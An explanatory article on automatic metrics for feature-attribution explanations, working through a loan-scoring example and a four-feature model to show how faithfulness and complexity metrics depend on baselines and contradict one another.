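# Automatic metrics for feature-attribution explanations: why faithfulness and complexity have no agreed definitions, and how the scores relate to human task performance

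## Feature attributions and the scores used to grade them

A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output of a machine-learning model. In a credit model the features might be income and debt. In an image classifier they are pixels, and software usually displays the numbers as a heatmap over the picture. Attributions are among the most common explanations in explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to help people understand model outputs. Regulators also have an interest in such explanations. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) cites the "right to explanation" in Europe's data protection regulation and the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they reject.

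Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and the methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. Nobody can extract the correct explanation from a large model to check these explanations against, so researchers score them for properties such as faithfulness or complexity. But each property has several incompatible formulas, and few researchers have checked whether people perform any task better with higher-scoring explanations.

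### A loan score with three features

Take an invented lender that scores applicants with a linear model, with income and debt in thousands of euros:

score = 300 + 4 × income − 6 × debt + 10 × years in current job

The lender approves anyone who scores 450 or more. One applicant earns 50, owes 20 and has held the same job for 3 years. The applicant's score is 300 + 200 − 120 + 30 = 410, so the lender refuses the application.

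The obvious attribution multiplies each weight by its feature's value, which gives +200 for income, −120 for debt and +30 for the job. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable for a linear model but point out that it implicitly compares each value with zero. The +200 is how much higher this applicant scores than the same applicant would with no income. Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* compares with the average instead, multiplying each weight by the feature's value minus its average. Suppose the average applicant earns 60, owes 15 and has 8 years in the job, for a score of 530.

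| Feature | Weight | This applicant | Average applicant | Attribution against zero | Attribution against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 50 | 60 | +200 | −40 |
| Debt | −6 | 20 | 15 | −120 | −30 |
| Years in job | 10 | 3 | 8 | +30 | −50 |
| Sum | | | | +110 | −120 |

Each column of attributions adds up to the applicant's score minus the score it is compared with (410 − 300 and 410 − 530). Both columns are arithmetically correct for the same model and applicant, but years in the job has the smallest attribution in one and the largest in the other.

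A natural way to check an attribution is to remove a feature and see how the output changes. A model with three inputs can't run on two, so the tester has to replace the removed feature with another value, called the baseline value. Whether the explanation passes depends on which baseline the tester picks. Replacing the applicant's income with 0 lowers the score by 200, to 210, as the first column implies. Replacing it with the average of 60 raises the score by 40, to 450, which matches the second column and gets the applicant the loan. Someone who tests the first column with the average as baseline therefore expects a fall of 200 but sees a rise of 40.

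Sarpong and Commey list the usual baselines: zeros, the population mean, a random draw from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. Chen and colleagues say the criteria for choosing a baseline are unclear, and they doubt that a neutral value always exists. In one of their examples, a linear model takes height, weight and gender as inputs. With a baseline of zero, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the programmer coded male as 0 and −10 if the programmer coded male as 1, even though the two models are equivalent.

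Attribution is harder when features interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 if an applicant has both a job and a guarantor, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant with both, removing either one (with zero as the baseline) lowers the output by 1. Attributing 1 to each would give a total of 2, which is more than the output itself. The standard solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. It adds the features one at a time in every possible order, records the change in output as each is added, and averages the changes for each feature. If the job is added first, it contributes 0 and the guarantor contributes 1. The other order swaps these amounts, so each feature gets one half. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), applies this averaging to a model's expected prediction as the features become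 known. Sarpong and Commey use the same product of two features to show that attributions depend on the baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with only a job, a method that follows the straight line from baseline to input gives the job 0 and the guarantor 1. They consider this and the equal split valid answers to different questions.

Some explanations, called rationales, name a subset of the features as important, such as "income and debt", without scoring them. A tester can keep those features, reset the rest and rerun the model, but resetting features again requires a baseline value.

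### Faithfulness, complexity, robustness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. Some papers call it fidelity, and Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, call it correctness. Many of the formulas for it build on the removal test above. Complexity is how much a user must process to use the explanation. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, define it as cognitive effort, but found in their survey of the literature that the formulas measure various notions of size. A less complex explanation can also be less faithful. In the loan example, an explanation that lists only the years in the job is easier to take in than one that lists all three features, but it leaves out 70 of the 120 points that separate the applicant from the average.

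Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The usual measure comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. Write φ(x) for the list of attributions at input x. Look at every input x′ within a small distance of x, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and keep the largest result:

L(x) = max over nearby x′ of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

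A large L means that some nearly identical input gets a very different explanation. Nobody can try every neighbour for a real model, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran a search limited to 200 evaluations for most methods and 40 for the slowest, which can miss the worst case. The search still found large differences. In one case, a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog changed the heatmap markedly, although the classifier predicted the same breed with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308.

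In the loan model, one more year in the job changes that feature's attribution by 10 points, an extra thousand of income changes its attribution by 4, and an extra thousand of debt by 6. The largest change is 10, so L is 10. L is the same for both columns of the table because subtracting a fixed average only shifts each attribution by a constant. The score therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, even though they rank the features differently. L also depends on the units, and would drop to 6 if time in the job were measured in months.

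A lower L is not always better, either, because an explanation that gave every applicant the same three numbers would have an L of zero. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) treats both extremes as faults, a large ratio as oversensitivity and a very small one as failure to respond to the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola decline to name an ideal value and use the ratio only to compare methods. They also say that whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer debugging a classifier wants to see the background noise it responds to, however erratic, while someone trying to learn about the phenomenon behind the data wants only the features the model consistently relies on.

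Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people think the important features are, whether or not the model uses them. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often measure it by comparing the words that an explanation highlights with the words that human annotators marked, or by asking people. Neither method examines how the model works. If the lender quietly replaced its formula with one that scores applicants by postcode but kept the old explanations, loan officers would still find them sensible, even though every one would be false.

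In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it. They conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

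They extend the warning from people's opinions to their task performance. A system that answers questions might highlight random content words in the text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. So good task performance does not show that an explanation is faithful. The example also shows that an explanation with a low faithfulness score can still be useful.

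Faithfulness therefore has no direct test. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating it as an open problem, because researchers can only use proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

### Why a formula stands in for people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, and most later work uses its terms. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, for instance doctors making diagnoses with and without the explanation. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that lay participants can do, so the researcher need not pay specialists. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the explanation with a formula. Automatic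 metrics belong to this third level.

The reasons for grading explanations with formulas rather than experiments on people are mostly practical. Such experiments take time, money and ethical approval, and Doshi-Velez and Kim grant that a machine-learning researcher may not have the resources for them. They also accept formulas when a method is still immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical. Subhash and colleagues see a role for computed properties in screening explanations, so that researchers run expensive user studies only on those with the properties the situation calls for. In practice, researchers often stop at the computed scores. Baer and colleagues report that most work in machine learning relies on functional evaluation and that user studies are comparatively rare, partly because of their cost.

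Using these scores to compare explanations assumes that people given a higher-scoring explanation will, on average, do better at their task. But the formula usually doesn't specify a task. A researcher who reports one faithfulness score as evidence of general quality therefore assumes that explanations rank in the same order for a judge, an engineer and a refused applicant. Using the score only to screen out unsuitable explanations requires a weaker assumption, but someone still has to know which properties the task needs.

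Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a formula is most appropriate once experiments on people have validated it, and that researchers who present sparser explanations as an advance are assuming someone has already shown that sparsity helps. Nine years later, Baer and colleagues write that whether more accurate explanations improve understanding is still largely untested. They suggest that users may not notice the difference between two explanations, or may ignore the part that differs. An imperfect explanation may also work well enough until its errors pass some threshold.

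### Tasks that measure the benefit to users

Task performance is how accurately people do a defined task with an explanation, compared with people who do it without one. Five tasks come up repeatedly.

In forward simulation, the user sees an input and its explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Baer and colleagues gave each participant 20 practice trials with feedback and then 20 test trials without. There were two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. In *CoAX* (2026), the participant predicts first without the explanation and then with it before seeing the AI's prediction, so researchers can compare the same person's predictions under both conditions. Researchers have to watch for shortcuts. Participants may guess an image classifier's answer just by looking at the image, and Baer and colleagues used artificial time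 series to prevent that. Signed attributions allow another shortcut. A user of the loan model who knows that the average score is 530 can add −40, −30 and −50 to get 410, and be right every time without learning anything about the weights.

In counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it, the user gets the input, the output and the explanation, and has to find what change would move the output to a desired value. In other versions, the user predicts the effect of a given change. The refused applicant needs 40 more points, so 10 thousand more in income would be enough, as would 4 more years in the job. Attributions are a poor guide for this task. The −50 beside "years in job" looks like a reason to leave, when staying longer would raise the score. *Shapley Values* warns against this reading, because the number describes a difference from the average, and its sign doesn't show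 whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. For a linear model, a careful user could recover the weight by dividing −50 by the 5-year gap, but this doesn't work for most other models.

An auditor or a lawyer may want to know whether a model uses a feature it should not, such as gender or a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. Researchers can test whether explanations reveal this by building some models that use the forbidden feature and some that do not, and counting how often participants tell them apart. The baseline matters a great deal for this task. In the gender example of Chen and colleagues, when male is coded as 0, an auditor who saw only men's explanations would find zero attribution to gender every time and might clear a model that uses it.

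Finding model errors can mean judging whether a single output is wrong, or spotting a systematic fault, such as a classifier responding to the background of a photograph. The imaginary highlighter that marks punctuation would do very well at judging single outputs but would be useless for finding the cause of a fault.

Making a decision with AI advice is the task closest to how many deployed systems work. The user sees the model's recommendation and the explanation, then makes the final decision, which the researcher compares with the correct answer. The result depends on both understanding and trust. Baer and colleagues caution that an effect on joint accuracy may come from people relying on the AI more or less, with no change in how well they understand it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined 3,735 cases of analysts working with an AI and explanations based on Shapley values. The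 explanations did not improve the analysts' objective performance but consistently raised their confidence, so measuring confidence alone would have made the explanations look successful.

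## How faithfulness is defined, and how the definitions contradict each other

Researchers have proposed many formulas for what makes an explanation good. Subhash and colleagues at Harvard collected them from five years of papers at ICML and NeurIPS, two large machine-learning conferences, then followed the citations and searched for the terms those papers used. They found papers using the same name for different quantities and several names for the same one. "Completeness" usually means that the attributions add up exactly to a change in the output, but one paper uses it for a score of whether a set of concepts holds enough information to predict the right label. What one paper calls robustness is called stability or fidelity in others, although fidelity is elsewhere a synonym for faithfulness. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties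 in Interpretable Machine Learning*, put the survey's total at over 100 formulations, with over 23 for robustness alone.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed practitioners for *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, and 44.1% reported not knowing how to assess the quality of an explanation.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use one small example to prove that the choice among three well-known faithfulness metrics can decide which explanation scores best. They also restate eight metrics in a common notation and sort them into three groups. The first group requires the attributions to match changes in the model's score, the second requires the score to change when the features the explanation identifies are disturbed, and the third requires those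 features to be enough by themselves.

Here s(x) is the model's score at input x, such as the probability a classifier gives to the class it predicts. A higher s means more support for the output being explained, and the class stays fixed when the input changes. The list of attributions is φ, and a rationale is R. If the explanation is a list of attributions and the metric needs a rationale, the usual rule is to take the k features with the highest attributions, which requires choosing k.

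"x without R" is the input with the features in R removed, and "only R" is the input with everything else removed. Removing a feature usually means resetting it to a baseline value. Sarpong and Commey distinguish this from another kind of removal, which averages the model's output over the data while holding the remaining features at their observed values. The two agree in general only if the features are independent, so they would give different results on lending data, where income and years in a job tend to rise together.

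### Attributions that should match score changes

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares the change that the attributions imply with the change that actually happens:

infidelity = average over I of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here I is a perturbation, a list of amounts to subtract from the features. The tester draws many perturbations from a distribution of their choice. For each one, the tester multiplies each attribution by the amount subtracted from its feature and adds up the results to get φ·I, then runs the model on the changed input to measure how much its score falls. Infidelity is the average squared difference between φ·I and that fall. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

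The infidelity formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, so it treats attributions as rates per unit. In the loan model, the weights 4, −6 and 10 have an infidelity of 0 for any perturbation. The contributions measured against the average applicant (−40, −30 and −50) score badly. Raising income from 50 to 60 adds 40 points to the loan score, but multiplying the contribution of −40 by the change of 10 implies a fall of 400. To score contributions, a tester has to recode each feature as 1 for present and 0 for removed, so that the change is always 1.

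Infidelity also favors some explanation methods because of how it is defined. According to Subhash and colleagues, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input, produces explanations that are optimal on this metric. Comparing LIME with its rivals on infidelity therefore partly measures what LIME was built to do.

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, describe two related formulas. Gradient matching measures the squared distance between the attributions and the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the model's output at that input. They say that many published faithfulness metrics reduce to it under certain settings. Function matching instead multiplies the attributions by the feature values, adds up the results and compares the total with the output itself:

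gradient matching error = ‖φ − gradient of f at x‖²

function matching error = ( φ·x − f(x) )²

Both errors are summed over the inputs that need explaining, and lower is better. They can contradict each other even on the loan model, where f(x) is 410. The true weights have a gradient matching error of 0. But 4 × 50 − 6 × 20 + 10 × 3 is only 110, so their function matching error is 300², or 90,000, because the formula leaves out the model's constant, 300. An absurd explanation that gives income a weight of 8.2 and the other two features 0 has a function matching error of 0, because 8.2 × 50 = 410, but a gradient matching error of about 154. Testing it on a few neighbouring applicants would show that it is wrong, but the function matching formula checks each explanation only at its own input.

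Faithfulness correlation is a looser test. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, fix a number n, draw random subsets S of n features, and reset each subset to the baseline:

faithfulness correlation = correlation over subsets S of ( sum of φ in S ) with ( s(x) − s(x without S) )

The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. Twenty features have 184,756 subsets of size 10, so testers sample them, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that this may make the estimate inaccurate. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every attribution leaves the score unchanged but would worsen a perfect infidelity score. The score still depends on the baseline. If the tester resets one loan feature at a time to the average, the attributions computed against the average get a score of 1 and those computed against zero get −0.47. If the tester resets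 features to zero instead, the two scores swap.

Other formulas in the survey by Subhash and colleagues require exact sums. Completeness in its usual sense requires all the attributions to add up to s(x) − s(baseline). Integrated gradients, which follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, always satisfies this. Both columns of the loan table also satisfy it, each for its own baseline, so completeness can't be used to choose between them. A stricter condition, sensitivity-n, requires an exact match for every subset of n features. Subhash and colleagues note that this holds only if the model is linear around the input and the baseline, though the size of the violation can still serve as a score.

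### Named features whose removal should move the score

Comprehensiveness comes from DeYoung and colleagues, who designed it for text. The tester deletes the words in the rationale and records how far the score falls:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Higher scores are better. If the rationale comes from a list of attributions, the tester takes the top k features and then ignores the attribution values. With k = 2, the attributions (12, 3, 2, 1) and (900, 800, 2, 1) therefore get the same score.

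Even this simple formula exists in two versions. Shanklin and colleagues keep the sign of the difference, as above, while Subhash and colleagues take its absolute value. This choice can change which explanation scores higher, as the refused loan applicant shows. Let s be the number of points by which the applicant misses the pass mark of 450, so that a higher s means more support for the refusal. Here s is 40. Resetting debt to zero lowers s by 120, to −80. Resetting income to zero raises s by 200, to 240, which the signed version counts as a fall of −200. The signed version therefore scores "debt" (120) above "income" (−200) as a one-feature explanation of the refusal. With absolute values, "income" scores higher, at 200 against 120, although the applicant's income counted in favour of approval.

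Comprehensiveness depends on k, and a way around choosing one is to try several values and average. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Samek and colleagues developed for image heatmaps, does this. In their main experiments they divided each image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the squares by the heatmap. They then replaced the pixels in the top square with random values, then those in the top two squares, and so on up to L squares:

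AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × sum for k = 0 to L of the average of [ s(x) − s(x with the top k squares randomised) ]

A high AOPC means that the score drops quickly, so the squares that matter are near the top of the heatmap's ranking. The deletion metric of Petsiuk and colleagues sets the ranked pixels to zero and takes the area under the curve of the remaining score. For this metric, lower is better, because a larger drop leaves a smaller area.

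The prediction gap on important features (PGI), from Agarwal and colleagues, adds random noise to numerical features instead of removing them:

PGI for one k = average of | s(x) − s(x with noise on the top k features) |

The published score is the area under the curve of this quantity as k varies, and higher is better. Whether PGI detects anything can depend on the size of the noise. Suppose s is 1 if the lender refuses and 0 if it approves. With noise of around one thousand euros or one year, the applicant would almost never gain the missing 40 points, so nearly every explanation would have a PGI of about 0. But resetting the years in the job to the average of 8 would raise the loan score to 460 and reverse the decision.

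Two other formulas in the survey also test for features that are wrongly marked as important in the explanation. Subset robustness is the smallest change to the top features alone that changes the model's classification, and smaller is better. The applicant's classification would change with 4 more years in the job, about 6.7 thousand less debt or 10 thousand more income, so "years in job" has the best score. If the model measured time in months, the 4 years would become 48 and "debt" would have the best score.

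The other formula, non-sensitivity, counts as errors both features that the model uses but that have zero attribution and features that it ignores but that have non-zero attribution. If the baseline is the average income of 60, an applicant who earned exactly 60 would get an attribution of 0 for income. This is correct for that baseline, but non-sensitivity counts it as an error because the model uses income.

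### Named features that should be enough by themselves

Sufficiency, also from DeYoung and colleagues, keeps the rationale and removes everything else:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

Lower is better, because a small difference means the named features nearly reproduce the original score. The name suggests that higher is better, and Subhash and colleagues relabel the metric "(in)sufficiency" for this or a similar reason. Their version again uses the absolute value.

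They describe comprehensiveness as a check for false positives, features that the explanation lists but the model doesn't need, and sufficiency as a check for false negatives, important features that the explanation leaves out. These descriptions fit only when every explanation names the same number of features. Otherwise, an explanation can add false positives without changing either score, as long as the model ignores those features. In a model where every feature adds support, listing all of them gives the best possible result on both metrics.

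Insertion is the counterpart of deletion. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the original pixels in the order of the heatmap:

insertion = area under the curve of s( blurred image with the top k pixels restored ) as k grows

Higher is better, since a good ranking should recover the score early. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) adds noise to all the features outside the top k and leaves the top k alone:

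PGU for one k = average of | s(x) − s(x with noise on all other features) |

A lower PGU is better, and the published score again covers several values of k. If the tester reset the other features to the baseline instead of adding noise, PGU for one k would equal the absolute-value version of sufficiency.

### A scheme for comparing the metrics

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite all eight metrics as three decisions. The tester decides which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each one, and how to combine the judgements into a single number. In their notation,

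Faith(e; x, s) = A over ω drawn from ν of ℓ(ω; s)

where e is the explanation, ν is the distribution of comparisons, ℓ is the rule for judging a comparison ω, and A combines the results, usually by taking the mean. Larger values always mean greater faithfulness, so they reverse the sign of metrics such as infidelity.

Infidelity can be rewritten by comparing x with x′ = x − I for each perturbation I drawn. The judgement is −( s(x) − s(x′) − φ·(x − x′) )², and the combination is the mean over all the perturbations. Comprehensiveness uses only one comparison, between x and x′ = x without R, so the judgement, s(x) − s(x′), is also the final score.

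Infidelity tests every explanation on the same altered inputs, but the explanation affects how the tester judges a comparison. Comprehensiveness uses the explanation to determine the altered input, then applies the same rule to judge every explanation.

| Metric | Altered inputs | Judgement of each | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations of x | Minus the squared error of φ·I | Mean |
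| Faithfulness correlation | x without random subsets of n features | Fall in score, paired with the sum of attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | x without R | Fall in score | Single value |
| AOPC | x with the top k regions randomised, several k | Fall in score | Mean |
| PGI | x with noise on the top k, several k | Absolute change in score | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only R | Minus the fall in score | Single value |
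| Insertion | Baseline with the top k restored, several k | Score itself | Mean |
| PGU | x with noise outside the top k, several k | Minus the absolute change in score | Mean |

Some pairs of metrics are closely related. AOPC and comprehensiveness use the same criterion and differ only in the altered inputs. PGI and PGU add the same kind of noise to opposite sets of features and have opposite signs.

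Almost any calculation would fit a scheme this general, so Shanklin and colleagues add restrictions. The tester may not use the model's outputs to select the comparisons, and the judgement may use only the scores of the original and altered inputs. Raising one judgement must never lower the combined score, although correlation, which combines pairs of numbers, is exempt. The explanation must affect either the comparisons or the judgement, and the rewritten metric must rank every pair of explanations as the original does. The scheme leaves out metrics that alter the model, such as ROAR, which removes features from the data and retrains the model.

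This last requirement means the table describes real differences between the metrics. Two metrics that rank explanations differently measure different quantities, so computing either one more precisely wouldn't make their rankings agree. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithfulness" leaves these choices open.

### Three metrics with three different winners

They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if there is at least one model, input and pair of explanations for which the metrics rank the two explanations in opposite orders. Their example uses a model with four features, A, B, C and D, each either on or off. All four are on in the input being explained, and removing a feature switches it off.

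| Features on | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 20 |
| B, C, D | 8 |
| A, C, D | 17 |
| A, B, D | 18 |
| A, B, C | 19 |
| A, B | 1 |
| B, C | 7 |
| C, D | 6 |
| A, D | 5 |
| Any one feature, or none | 0 |

The scores for the other two pairs don't enter the calculation. The model is a reasonable one, since switching on another feature never lowers the score. Dividing all scores and attributions by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities without changing the rankings.

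Three explanations compete, and each rationale consists of the two features with the highest attributions:

- the AB explanation, with attributions (12, 3, 2, 1)
- the BC explanation, with attributions (2, 4, 3, 1)
- the CD explanation, with attributions (2, 1, 4, 3)

For infidelity, the tester removes one feature at a time, each with equal probability. The score falls by 20 − 8 = 12 without A, and by 3, 2 and 1 without B, C and D. The AB explanation matches all four numbers, so its infidelity is 0. The others are:

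BC: [ (2 − 12)² + (4 − 3)² + (3 − 2)² + (1 − 1)² ] / 4 = 102 / 4 = 25.5

CD: [ (2 − 12)² + (1 − 3)² + (4 − 2)² + (3 − 1)² ] / 4 = 112 / 4 = 28

For sufficiency, the tester keeps only the two named features. A and B alone score 1, so the AB explanation gets 20 − 1 = 19. The BC explanation gets 20 − 7 = 13, and the CD explanation gets 20 − 6 = 14.

To measure comprehensiveness, the tester removes the two named features. Removing A and B lowers the model's score by 14, to 6. Removing B and C lowers it by 15, to 5, and removing C and D lowers it by 19, to 1.

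| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| BC | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| CD | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. Any two of the three metrics also rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders, as the definition requires. For example, BC scores better than CD on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. One such case is enough for the proof, but finding out how often reversals happen with real models requires experiments.

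The reversals come from interactions between the features. C and D can substitute for each other, so removing C alone causes a drop of only 2 points and removing D alone a drop of 1. Removing both causes a drop of 19, because A and B contribute almost nothing without at least one of them. Infidelity, with one feature removed at a time, doesn't measure the effect of losing both C and D, so explanations that give them low attributions score better. Comprehensiveness is measured by removing them together, which produces the largest drop of the three. Sufficiency depends on how well a pair works without the other features, and B and C do slightly better than C and D.

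The three metrics would not conflict here if the model had no interactions. Suppose the score were a constant 2 plus 12 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. The total would still be 20, and removing any one of the four would lower the score by the same amount as before, so the infidelity scores wouldn't change. Sufficiency would be 3 for AB, 13 for BC and 15 for CD, and comprehensiveness would be 15, 5 and 3. The AB explanation would score best on all three metrics.

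When features interact, one number per feature isn't enough to describe the effect of removing every possible group of features. To match the single removals, the attributions of C and D must be 2 and 1, but to match the removal of both, they must add up to 19. The drops from removing each of the four features on its own add up to 18, but removing all four together lowers the score by 20, so no attribution can satisfy sensitivity-n for both n = 1 and n = 4. Subhash and colleagues note more generally that an attribution gives each feature its own importance even when the output depends on several features acting together.

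Changing the perturbations can reverse the result of a single metric. Suppose the tester computes infidelity by removing C and D together instead of one feature at a time. The real fall is 19, but the AB explanation implies a fall of 3, so its squared error is 256. The errors for BC and CD are 225 and 144, so CD moves from last place to first. An infidelity score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports how the tester perturbed the input.

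Metrics from the same group can also disagree. If we double the AB attributions to (24, 6, 4, 2) and remove one feature at a time, their faithfulness correlation is still a perfect 1, compared with −0.10 for the BC explanation. But their infidelity is now 39.5, which is worse than the 25.5 for BC.

The metrics still disagree when they average over k. AOPC removes features in the order of their attributions until none are left, then averages the fall in the model's score. For the AB explanation, the remaining scores are 20, 8, 6, 0 and 0, so the average fall is (0 + 12 + 14 + 20 + 20) / 5 = 13.2. The BC explanation gets 11.6 and the CD explanation 12.2. AB scores highest on AOPC, although CD scored highest on comprehensiveness, which measures each removal in the same way. The insertion curve starts with all four features off and switches them on in order. The areas under it are 7.5 for AB,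 9 for BC and 8.25 for CD, so BC scores highest, as it did on sufficiency.

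## How complexity is defined, and its conflict with faithfulness

Every faithfulness metric compares an explanation with the model, but most complexity metrics need only the explanation, so a tester could compute them from the loan table without knowing the lender's formula. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as cognitive effort, yet none of the complexity formulas for attributions in their survey includes anything about the user. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) write in *Explaining Explanations* that whether a person can understand a description depends on that person's cognition, knowledge and biases. These formulas would still give an explanation the same score for a loan officer who reads twenty a day as for an applicant who reads one.

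### Counting features and measuring spread

The simplest metric counts the features that have a non-zero attribution:

count = number of features i with φᵢ ≠ 0

*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) uses the number of nonzero attributions as its basic measure of complexity, and a lower count means a simpler explanation. Each nonzero attribution adds one to the count, whether its value is 0.001 or 1,000.

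Bhatt and colleagues measure how evenly the attributions are spread. They drop the signs, divide each attribution by the total to get a share p, and compute the entropy of the shares:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / sum over j of |φⱼ|

entropy = − sum over i of pᵢ × ln pᵢ

Lower entropy again means a simpler explanation, and features with a zero share add nothing to it. The entropy is 0 if one feature has the whole attribution, which Bhatt and colleagues consider the simplest explanation. It reaches its maximum, ln d nats, when all d features have equal shares. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally important features, so 0.69 nats corresponds to two features.

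Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, use the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality. One way to write it is:

Gini = sum over all i and j of | |φᵢ| − |φⱼ| | / ( 2d × sum over i of |φᵢ| )

The Gini index ranges from 0, when all attributions are equal, to 1 − 1/d, when one of the d features has all the attribution, so a higher value means a sparser explanation. Chalasani and colleagues want sparse attributions so that customers, data scientists and regulators can get the reason for a loan decision in simple terms. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) adopts the index on the grounds that sparser output makes the important features easier for people to see. That may well be true, but the index measures only how unequal the attributions are, not how easily people can see which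 features matter.

The scores can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the reader. Both columns of the loan table list three features, so the count is 3 for each. With a baseline of zero, the attributions (+200, −120, +30) have an entropy of 0.90 and a Gini of 0.32. With the average as the baseline, they (−40, −30, −50) have an entropy of 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three features, and a Gini of 0.11. The choice of baseline therefore makes an explanation of the same decision look more or less complex. Because the scores ignore signs, a list in which every feature counts against the applicant can also score the same as one that mixes points for and against, although the mixed list probably takes more thought.

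### Two explanations that the metrics order differently

Take two explanations with four features each, A = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and B = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0).

The entropy of A is −0.97 × ln 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 × ln 0.01 = 0.030 + 0.138, or about 0.17. The entropy of B is −2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

In A, the large attribution differs from each of the three small ones by 0.96. Counting each pair in both orders gives 6 × 0.96 = 5.76, and dividing by 2 × 4 × 1 gives a Gini index of 0.72. In B, each 0.5 differs from each zero by 0.5, so the sum is 8 × 0.5 = 4 and the index is 0.50.

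| Metric | A | B | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of non-zero attributions (lower is simpler) | 4 | 2 | B |
| Entropy in nats (lower is simpler) | 0.17 | 0.69 | A |
| Gini index (higher is simpler) | 0.72 | 0.50 | A |

The three attributions of 0.01 cause the disagreement. They make up three of the four items in the count but only 3% of the total attribution, so they have little effect on the entropy or the Gini index.

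The display and the task determine which result is closer to a user's effort. In a letter that gives one sentence per feature, A takes four sentences and B takes two. In a bar chart, A is one long bar with three slivers that most people would ignore. Rounding to one decimal place turns A into (1.0, 0, 0, 0), and its count falls from 4 to 1, below B's. A user who wants only the main reason will find A easier, but a user who has to predict the effect of changing the third feature needs its attribution of 0.01.

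Software may also hide part of the list. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, suggest that when there are many features, people who check explanations should see only a few top-ranked ones, to reduce their cognitive load. If the software always shows the top two, the reader sees two numbers for both A and B, regardless of the scores computed from the full lists.

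The Gini index also rises when the model has more inputs with zero attribution. Suppose the model has four more inputs and B gives them all zero. The index rises from 0.50 to 0.75, while the count and the entropy don't change. A reader who sees only the non-zero attributions sees the same two numbers as before. A related problem occurs with images of handwritten digits, which are mostly black pixels, so even an ordinary model can get a high Gini index on them. For these images, Chalasani and colleagues reported how much the index improved over the ordinary model's.

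### How few features keep the prediction

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also propose a metric that requires running the model. Effective complexity is the smallest number of top-ranked features that keeps the prediction within a tolerance ε:

effective complexity = smallest k for which the average of ℓ( f(x), f(x with the top k kept and the rest redrawn) ) < ε

Here ℓ measures the prediction error, and the ranking uses the absolute values of the attributions. "Redrawn" means the other features take random values, so the error is an average over many draws. The test is close to sufficiency, except that the tester sets the largest acceptable error and finds k, rather than setting k and measuring the error.

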